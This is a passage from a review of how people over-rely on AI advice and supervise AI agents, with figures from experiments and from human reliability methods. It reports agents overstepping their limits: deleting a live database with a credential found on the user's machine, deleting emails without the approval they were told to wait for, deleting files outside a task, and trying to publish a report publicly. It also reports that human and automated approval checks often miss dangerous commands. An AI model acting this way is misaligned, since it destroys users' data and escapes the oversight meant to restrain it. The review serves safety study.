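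*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a larger experiment, which Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app. Some used a basic chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment, and others used one of two assistants that followed a structured series of steps. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and equally safe, and more of the people who had them felt prepared.

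Both results are encouraging, but they rest on participants' opinions and clinicians' ratings of conversations. They cannot show whether the gap has narrowed without measuring how often users reach the right conclusion. Opinions are a poor substitute for that measure. In the Oxford study, participants using GPT-4o recommended AI more warmly than the control group but named fewer relevant conditions.

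The written scenarios could also bias the Oxford figures in either direction. Real patients can answer follow-up questions that a scenario doesn't cover, and they have far more reason to read the reply carefully. But the participants had every relevant fact in front of them, while a real patient may be frightened or in pain and may have forgotten when the symptoms began. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and people might do worse with rare ones.

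The size of the gap probably depends on what the user already knows. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 34 students diagnosed written cases with a language model and 34 without. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it got it right. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, the two things the Oxford participants found hardest.

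## How often do people accept a wrong answer, and what changes the rate?

In recent experiments, AIs that argued for a wrong answer persuaded from 21% to 96% of participants. The rate depended mostly on how sure people were of their own answer and on whether anyone had told them when the AI was wrong. Many design changes make people more or less willing to follow advice in general, but few have made them better at telling good advice from bad.

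The Oxford medical trial cannot show how often people accept wrong answers, because its researchers did not control when the assistants were wrong. In most of the experiments below, the researchers chose the wrong answers in advance, so they knew how many chances participants had to accept one.

### Four measures of reliance

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, and it wrongly says yes. Before asking, 40 already believed they could. Afterwards 70 believe it, because 30 of the other 60 have changed their minds.

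Of the 100 people, 70 accept the wrong advice, so the human error probability (HEP) for over-reliance is 70%. That includes 40 people who would have been wrong without the assistant. The switch fraction excludes them and counts only the 60 who at first disagree with the advice. Of those, 30 then adopt it, so the switch fraction is 50%.

Weight of advice applies to numerical answers and measures how far people move towards the advice:

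weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

People typically give advice from others a weight of about one third, meaning they move a third of the way from their own estimate to the advised one, according to earlier research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). For example, someone who expects a boiler repair to cost £200 and hears £500 from an assistant would give the advice that weight by settling on £300.

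Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers often report it as a share of all decisions, which can be misleading. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts all its advice scores 90% while catching no errors.

People can have a high error rate even without bad advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. When GPT-4 gave them a wrong verdict, trained tutors followed it 66% of the time and other participants 76% of the time. Without a verdict, the two groups got 52% and 54% of these cases wrong. The bad advice multiplied the error rate by only 1.3 to 1.4.

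### An adviser that argues for the wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments using questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Participants first answered 30 questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

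The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so the results for that conversation measure how often participants switched answers.

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser right so far | Adviser half right so far | Adviser wrong so far |
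|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant confident and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Participant confident (experiment 4, GPT-5) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, and participants had started out 95% confident in the right one. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of participants to abandon the right answer when they got no feedback, and 21% when they did. In the other group without feedback, the figure was 38%, and the difference between that and 48% could be due to chance.

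Feedback had the opposite effect when the adviser's earlier answers had been right, raising the switch fraction from 38% to 67% even though the fifth answer was just as wrong. Participants had learned how far to trust the adviser, but this did not help them judge the fifth answer. Real assistants are right most of the time, and the more clearly users can see that, the more persuasive a rare error may become.

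Trust in the adviser also started high. In the second experiment, participants without feedback were as easy to persuade as those in the first experiment who had seen the adviser get everything right. When they rated how often the adviser made mistakes on a seven-point scale, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, yet they followed both about 90% of the time. This is why *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as a behaviour and treats trust as a separate attitude. A survey of users' trust could therefore miss most over-reliance.

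Argument also made people more likely to switch answers. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a line stating which answer was correct. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood in the fifth conversation, compared with 33% for human advisers. The human advisers often had to defend an answer they did not understand, so this comparison is weak evidence about advice from someone who knows the subject, such as a pharmacist.

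### "Cognitive surrender" and the lost "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and they propose AI as a third system that can support or replace the other two. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

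Faulty AI lowered participants' accuracy with or without time pressure, and even when they received payment and feedback. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a reasoning test deferred to it more often.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word, because it is sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right, even though that inevitably means following some wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some participants could also consult a model called Step 3.5 Flash, which had no reliable way of knowing these details but answered anyway.

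In the fourth of the five studies, half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last column of the table is 100% minus the first two columns.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
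| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Access to the AI more than doubled the rate of wrong answers. The extra wrong answers mostly replaced "I don't know", but some replaced right answers that people would have given on their own. When money was at stake, participants lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while declining every question would have lost them nothing.

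Access to the AI also raised participants' confidence, from an average of 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in an earlier study in the series. Someone that confident probably won't check with a pharmacist, as an unsure person might. Declining to answer therefore leaves a chance to find the right answer elsewhere, which a measure based only on right and wrong answers would miss.

Displaying the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now put summaries above their results, had about the same effect as letting people request it. But film trivia is an extreme case, because few participants could have known the answer and they had no reason to suspect that the AI was weak on this subject. The study also cannot show whether people recognise good advice, because they hardly ever received any.

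### Willingness to follow and ability to discriminate

If one group accepts less wrong advice than another, it may be better at spotting errors, or it may just accept less advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates these explanations. A radar operator who reports every flicker misses no aircraft but raises many false alarms. If the operator becomes more cautious, he or she will raise fewer false alarms but miss more aircraft, and only a better radar or more skill can reduce both kinds of error.

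For advice, the calculation starts with the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they accept. A function called z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The ability to discriminate, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two positions:

d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

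The measure d′ describes how well a person tells right advice from wrong. It is the z-score of the rate at which they accept right advice minus the z-score of the rate at which they accept wrong advice. The average of the two z-scores measures their overall willingness to follow advice. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, while someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of 2.

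In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people listings for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable. An AI had assessed the photographs and the specifications, and its overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars. One group saw only that verdict. Another also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each of the three verdicts.

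The table gives the results for these two groups and the same calculation for the tutoring study and for Jones and colleagues' experiments. The Jones calculation covers conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record so far did not indicate whether it was right.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Willingness | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
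| Cars, three verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Praise, trained tutors | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Praise, other participants | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Conversations with an AI adviser | 81% | 71% | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The fuller car display raised willingness a lot. It also raised d′, but by an amount that could easily be chance. Participants took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a sign that the AI was right, though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two agreed. Participants did not become more careful when the two disagreed.

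The only apparent effect of the tutors' training was that they accepted less advice than the other participants, both right and wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, was practically the same. They may not have had useful expertise, since they were no more accurate than the others without AI.

All the d′ values are low. Pooling people with different habits tends to lower d′, so individuals may check slightly better than these values suggest, but not well enough to be reliable. The tutoring study suggests that seeing the advice makes checking worse. Without seeing GPT-4's verdict, tutors gave the same answer as GPT-4 in 75% of the cases it got right and 52% of those it got wrong, a d′ of 0.63. After they saw the verdict, d′ fell to 0.41.

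An assistant does not necessarily harm users who are poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The fuller car display raised overall accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, because participants accepted more advice and three quarters of it was right. Accepting all of it would have raised their accuracy to 75%.

The answer changes if one error does more harm than the other. For every 100 cars, the fuller display led people to accept 7.2 more right verdicts (75 × 0.096) and 2.1 more wrong ones (25 × 0.084). If accepting a wrong verdict does more than 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (7.2 / 2.1), the display makes people worse off despite the better score. Accepting a wrong answer about a painkiller that might cause internal bleeding could easily do that much more harm than rejecting a right one. If the assistant were right 99% of the time and acceptance changed by the same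 amounts, the threshold would be about 113 times.

### Clinicians and pilots

Researchers studied automation bias in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews this work for specialists in nuclear risk. In studies of computerised advice, clinicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of consultations.

That rate probably has a different denominator from the 48% in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, so it may not be as much better as it looks. The adviser in that experiment was always wrong and argued for its answers, whereas clinicians using an aid that is usually right have few chances to make this error. When researchers deliberately made a computer's readings of heart traces inaccurate, junior doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

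In a large experiment using written cases, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's output came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

Some pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Asking users whether they would check an assistant's advice is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether they do.

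Stein also describes errors of omission, which most of the chatbot experiments leave out. An assistant that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin without mentioning the interaction has said nothing false, but the patient may assume the combination is safe. In one set of experiments, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag, so an analyst who counted a second person as an independent check would overestimate the chance that someone catches the error.

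### Influences as ratios

For each influence with usable figures, the table gives the rate with the influence divided by the rate without it, like a weight in IDHEAS-ECA. Most of the rates measure how often people accepted wrong advice, but those in the last four rows measure something else.

| Influence | Study | Rate without it | Rate with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser wrong so far | Jones and colleagues | 48% | 21% | 0.44 |
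| Feedback, adviser right so far | Jones and colleagues | 38% | 67% | 1.8 |
| Conversation instead of a bare answer, adviser wrong so far, no feedback | Jones and colleagues | 16% | 48% | 3.0 |
| Training as a tutor | Chen and colleagues | 76% | 66% | 0.87 |
| Written explanation | Chen and colleagues | 72% | 78% | 1.08 |
| Written explanation | Mishra and colleagues | 60% | 62% | 1.04 (may be chance) |
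| Separate verdicts for photographs and specifications | Mishra and colleagues | 58% | 64% | 1.10 |
| Payment for accuracy (wrong answers of any kind) | Marcoccia and colleagues | 87% | 76% | 0.87 |
| Inaccurate computer readings (wrong heart diagnoses) | Stein | 43% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Assistant sometimes abstains, self-rated experts (sound advice accepted) | Wolczynski and colleagues | 38% | 53% | 1.4 |
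| Assistant sometimes abstains, other users (sound advice accepted) | Wolczynski and colleagues | 73% | 68% | 0.93 (may be chance) |

Feedback gives the largest reduction in the table, with a ratio of 0.44, but this estimate comes from two groups of about 50 people, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.8. The reduction is also hard to achieve outside a laboratory, where people may not find out for decades that an answer about a pension was wrong.

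Even when people see errors, they may react too weakly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed at 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts to draw diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Bids were only 22% lower in the group that saw the most failures than in the group that saw the fewest, although the tool's success rate was 44% lower. Failures on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than failures on hard ones.

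In the tutoring study, people accepted wrong advice slightly more often when it came with an explanation. In the car study, the effect of explanations on wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. In both studies, explanations led people to accept more correct advice.

When an assistant sometimes withholds advice, the effect on people's willingness to accept its other advice may depend on how knowledgeable they consider themselves. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance. For one group, the assistant withheld its advice on two of the decisions, and participants knew in advance that it would advise only selectively. On the last two decisions, people in this group who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more willing to accept its advice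 than similar people in the other group. People who did not consider themselves knowledgeable were, if anything, less willing. All the advice was sound, so the experiment gives no rate for accepting wrong answers. It also doesn't measure the most obvious benefit of abstention, that users cannot accept a wrong answer the assistant never gave.

### Warnings, sources and forced reflection

For several other influences, evidence suggests whether they raise or lower the rate, but gives no comparable figure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and finds the weakest and most mixed results for the simplest remedy, a general warning. In a randomised trial, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much diagnostic advice medical students took. In another experiment, warning people about AI as a source lowered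 their trust in AI generally but did not reduce the effect of particular false claims. The US Food and Drug Administration considers warnings a weak safety measure, and this seems to be true for chatbots as well.

More specific information works better. Telling people where a system tends to fail helped them find its errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, perhaps because a link makes checking easier. For the man with the sore knee, a link to the official leaflet on warfarin would probably help more than a warning that the assistant makes mistakes.

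Wolczynski and colleagues cite evidence that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", can also reduce over-reliance when people are looking up information. This should improve discrimination only if the assistant sounds unsure mainly when it is wrong. Hedging every answer would only lower willingness.

Forced reflection, which makes people think before they can accept advice, reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. Like the tutors, people accepted less right advice as well as less wrong advice.

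### Can an analyst multiply these ratios?

The formulas in human reliability analysis (HRA) suit rare errors. Multiplying a base rate of 0.48 by a ratio of 2.1, for example, gives a probability above 1. The weights in IDHEAS-ECA have the same problem.

SPAR-H's correction avoids this by multiplying the odds, but the choice between odds and probabilities can change which group feedback appears to help more. When the adviser had always been wrong, feedback cut the switch fraction from 48% to 21% among confident participants (a ratio of 0.44) and from 89% to 61% among unsure ones (0.69). Feedback helped confident participants more by these ratios, but it helped unsure participants more by the odds of switching, which fell to 0.29 of their original value for confident participants and 0.19 for unsure ones. Neither measure is constant across the two groups, so it is safer to use a rate measured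 in similar conditions than to carry a ratio over from different ones.

The car study is a small test of how influences combine. Wrong advice persuaded people 56% of the time with the overall verdict alone, 64% with separate verdicts and 60% with an explanation. Multiplying the two effects predicts 68% for both together, and adding them predicts 67%. The actual figure was 65%, which is too close to both predictions to show whether analysts should multiply or add.

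A bigger problem is that an assistant may fail on the same cases that people find difficult, as GPT-4 tended to do in the tutoring study. People working without AI in that study got 22% to 25% of answers wrong where GPT-4 was right, and 52% to 54% wrong where it was wrong. An analyst who measured how well users judge typical answers, and assumed they would judge the assistant's errors equally well, would be too optimistic.

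### Which experiments resemble real use

People usually consult an assistant about something they don't know, have mostly had good answers from it before and seldom find out whether the latest one was right. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the group whose adviser had been right four times comes closest to this situation. On a question they were unsure about, 90% switched to the adviser's answer, although in that experiment the answer was wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, which did include feedback, 96% switched when a previously reliable adviser argued for a falsehood, but this figure is based on only 24 people.

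An analyst might therefore start with an acceptance rate of about 0.9 for a patient who has no idea whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. If his pharmacist has firmly told him it isn't, a better starting point is 0.38, or 0.19 if the assistant states the wrong answer without arguing for it. These rates come from students discussing puzzles with a model instructed to persuade them. A patient's rate could be lower because he has more reason to be careful, but he may also have relied on the same assistant for years, while the students had used theirs for only a few minutes.

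The other tasks are realistic in different respects. People do ask whether a used car is overpriced, but these participants were not spending their own money. The clinicians were real professionals, but their patients were hypothetical. The tutoring task, in which people spent about six or seven seconds on each verdict, is more like checking a colleague's work in bulk than asking for advice.

In most of these experiments, participants also had little chance to look anything up. Jones and colleagues told their participants not to, and excluded anyone who admitted to it. A real patient can read the leaflet in the packet, which might catch many of the errors that researchers count as final. Blanchard and colleagues found that studies seldom measure whether people check an answer. They recommend recording attempts to check separately from successes, since someone can check an answer and still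 miss the mistake. In one study that tracked behaviour, 77 participants worked with a model that sometimes gave plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it most often pasted in whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

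## What mistakes do people make when the assistant can act for them?

Many assistants can now send messages, edit files, run commands and spend money. Developers call these assistants agents. Their users judge fewer answers but must supervise more actions, some of which are irreversible. In one large experiment, people approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time.

Suppose the man with the sore knee lets an agent order from his online pharmacy. His part of the job has four steps.

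1. He states the goal. "Get me something for my knee" leaves out the warfarin and sets no limit on what the agent may buy.
2. He grants access. The agent only needs to place one order, but he may connect his whole email account because that is the quickest option on the screen.
3. He approves actions. The agent asks before paying, and he may agree without reading which tablets are in the basket.
4. He checks the result. If he skips this, he finds out about the ibuprofen when the parcel arrives, or never.

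In a shop, a pharmacist might have asked about his other medicines. By ordering for him, the agent removes that chance of recovery.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the requests for commands and file changes.

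The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises steadily with use. According to the study's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of everything by default, so part of the rise may be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them have switched from approving each step to watching the work.

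The human error probability (HEP) has to be calculated from dangerous requests alone. Most requests are harmless, and someone who approves everything makes no harmful error until a dangerous request appears, so an approval rate of 97% is not an error rate.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests, using 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, so the human error probability (HEP) was 910 / 1,053, or 86%. The HEP was about 83% when the command appeared early in a session and about 95% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. That is an increase by a factor of only 1.14, but it means the share of testers who caught the command fell by about 70%. The change looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal as they see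 it repeatedly.

Anthropic also tested an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused only six of the 116 it missed, but would have refused about 16 if the two checks were independent. On THERP's scale, the dependence is (0.948 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.864), or about 0.62, which is between high and complete. Presumably some dangerous commands look harmless, so both checks miss them. A user acting as the second check therefore catches less than the overall rate of 14% suggests.

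In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default and justified the change with these results. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A single unusual request may get more attention than the fiftieth in a row, but the testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

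Web browsers provide an older and much larger record of how people respond to interruptions like these. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. The table shows how often users continued to the website despite the warning.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
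| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed the first two warnings, which are almost always right. The third is often a false alarm, caused for instance by a badly configured website. An agent's permission requests are more like the third, since nearly all of them concern something harmless.

Habituation may explain part of the gap between the browsers on the third warning. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so Chrome users probably saw more warnings. But Akhawe and Felt could not follow most individuals for long enough to confirm this explanation, and they point out that the repeated warnings also distort the rate. If someone leaves one suspicious site and visits a second one nine times, Firefox records one acceptance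 in two warnings (50%) and Chrome records nine in ten (90%), for identical behaviour. Chrome also did not let users continue to certain important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to make people more careful. Users of Chrome's experimental "nightly" version, which is meant for advanced users, ignored 54.8% of warnings about harmful software, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving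 agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%). Heavier users may simply hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The browser research also gives a reason to doubt the 86% from Anthropic's experiment. In an earlier laboratory study, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and the code wasn't theirs. People working on their own files would probably catch more, though nobody has measured how many.

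### Actions that nobody asked for

A dangerous command is an extreme case. More often, an agent does something plausible that the user never requested. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a study from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded the authority their users gave them in 19.2% of test runs.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people would stop such actions. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were not. One group approved or refused each action individually. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance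 ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, deleting, publishing and reading private data. The table gives the share of requests that each group approved.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Model filtered first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
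| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last row overstates user error, because approving something unrequested doesn't always make the outcome worse. A call to the airport is harmless, and excluding it lowers the first group's rate from 40% to 32%. Some people may have wanted the insurance. The public post is the clearest mistake, because strangers could learn from it that the user's home may be empty. Even in the most cautious group, a fifth of people allowed it.

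People were still much better at judging actions than at judging advice. The first group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the advice experiments. This is probably because people know what they asked for but often don't know whether an answer is true.

Setting rules in advance did not help. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. The third column covers only the requests they saw, so it excludes everyone who chose "never". Across all opportunities, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later and without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

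Both groups with fewer requests approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. Perhaps they assumed the system had already dealt with anything risky. A developer that cuts the number of requests to prevent fatigue therefore shouldn't assume people will examine the remaining ones more closely.

### Three accidents in 2026

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was working on something unrelated when it found an access token (a stored credential) on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access,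 but Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

Anyone who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent directly by a program took effect at once. The backups disappeared from view too. Railway eventually recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs (Railway, 2026). *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the timeline of PocketOS's founder. He blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

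Two months earlier, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction when it condensed the messages to fit its working memory. It started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. SmarterArticles quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake".

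The third case involved a user outside the technology industry. In November, William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of other notes. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that he recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that nobody has disclosed which model or interface he used, so the cause is unclear.

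| Accident | Agent's failure | User's error | Interface's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted live data while working on something else | Kept an account-wide token within the agent's reach | Made the broadest token easy to choose, with no undo |
| Yue's inbox | Acted without the approval it was told to wait for | Relied on an instruction that had worked on a small test inbox | Gave no working way to stop it from a phone |
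| Baude's notes | Deleted files outside the task | Possibly gave access to more files than necessary | Unknown |

The known user errors all happened before the damage, when people decided what the agent could access and how to restrain it. Reading approval requests more carefully would not have corrected them.

Agents can also disclose information by accident. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it and prompted the user to decide what to do. A tired user who saw only a request to upload a file might have agreed.

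### What human reliability analysis covers

HRA already has terms for several of these errors. Yue thought the agent would only make suggestions, but it had begun to act, which engineers call mode confusion. HRA also covers missing feedback. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. An analyst using SPAR-H would count this as a misleading display. Uncertainty about whether the person or the agent is responsible for checking fits the coordination function in IDHEAS-ECA, although that function concerns teams of people.

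The methods also account for speed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a deletion too fast for a user to notice and stop, so a SPAR-H analyst would treat failure as certain, however alert the user was.

HRA methods fit less well where the agent chooses its own steps, because an analyst begins with a list of tasks and nobody can list in advance every request an agent will make. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a user denies permission, so an event tree can't treat a correct refusal as the end of a branch. HRA does cover errors similar to granting too much access, such as leaving a valve open after maintenance, but engineers know what an open valve can do, and the effects of excess access are harder to predict.

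### Reports without a denominator

Collections of accidents do not record the number of opportunities for error, so they cannot be used to calculate a human error probability (HEP). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the requests were uninformative, with some reports counted in both groups. The 105 cases are 36% of the reports, but this is not the rate at which users fail. The counts also do not show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than answering unclear requests. If the 80 reports came from 40 million sessions and the 31 from five million, automatic approval would have the lower rate, at two reports per million sessions against about six.

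The incident counts used as numerators are incomplete too, because a founder or well-known professor can draw attention to a deleted file, while someone who quietly restores a backup doesn't report the loss. Accounts of the same event also disagree. The OECD records "significant data loss" at PocketOS, but Railway says the customer got all the data back.

Developers have the missing numbers but don't always publish them in a usable form. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. If the system flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 5,000 of every million automated ones, there would be 63 harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 120 with the automated check, and the automated check would look worse.

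A developer could get a proper error rate by sampling requests at random from users who consent, having engineers decide which ones were harmful, and counting how many of those the users approved. This would be slow, because if one request in 10,000 were harmful, the engineers would have to read about a million to find 100. Planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, lets a developer create as many opportunities for error as it wants, but so far this has been done only with people who had nothing of their own to lose.

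## Can simulated users replace real ones in testing?

A developer can run thousands of conversations with simulated users overnight, but simulated users make fewer and different mistakes than real users do. In three direct comparisons, the assistant mostly looked better with simulated users than with real ones. Simulated users are useful for comparing versions of an assistant before a human trial, but nobody has yet shown that they can be used to estimate an error rate.

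### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is usually a general-purpose language model with instructions to play a person. A simulation of the man with the sore knee would have five parts:

- a persona, such as an impatient 68-year-old with little medical knowledge
- a goal, which is to find out which painkiller to buy
- hidden facts, including the warfarin, which the assistant learns only if the simulated user mentions them
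- a stopping rule, for instance that he leaves once he has an answer or after ten messages
- a scorer, either a program or another model, which decides how the conversation turned out

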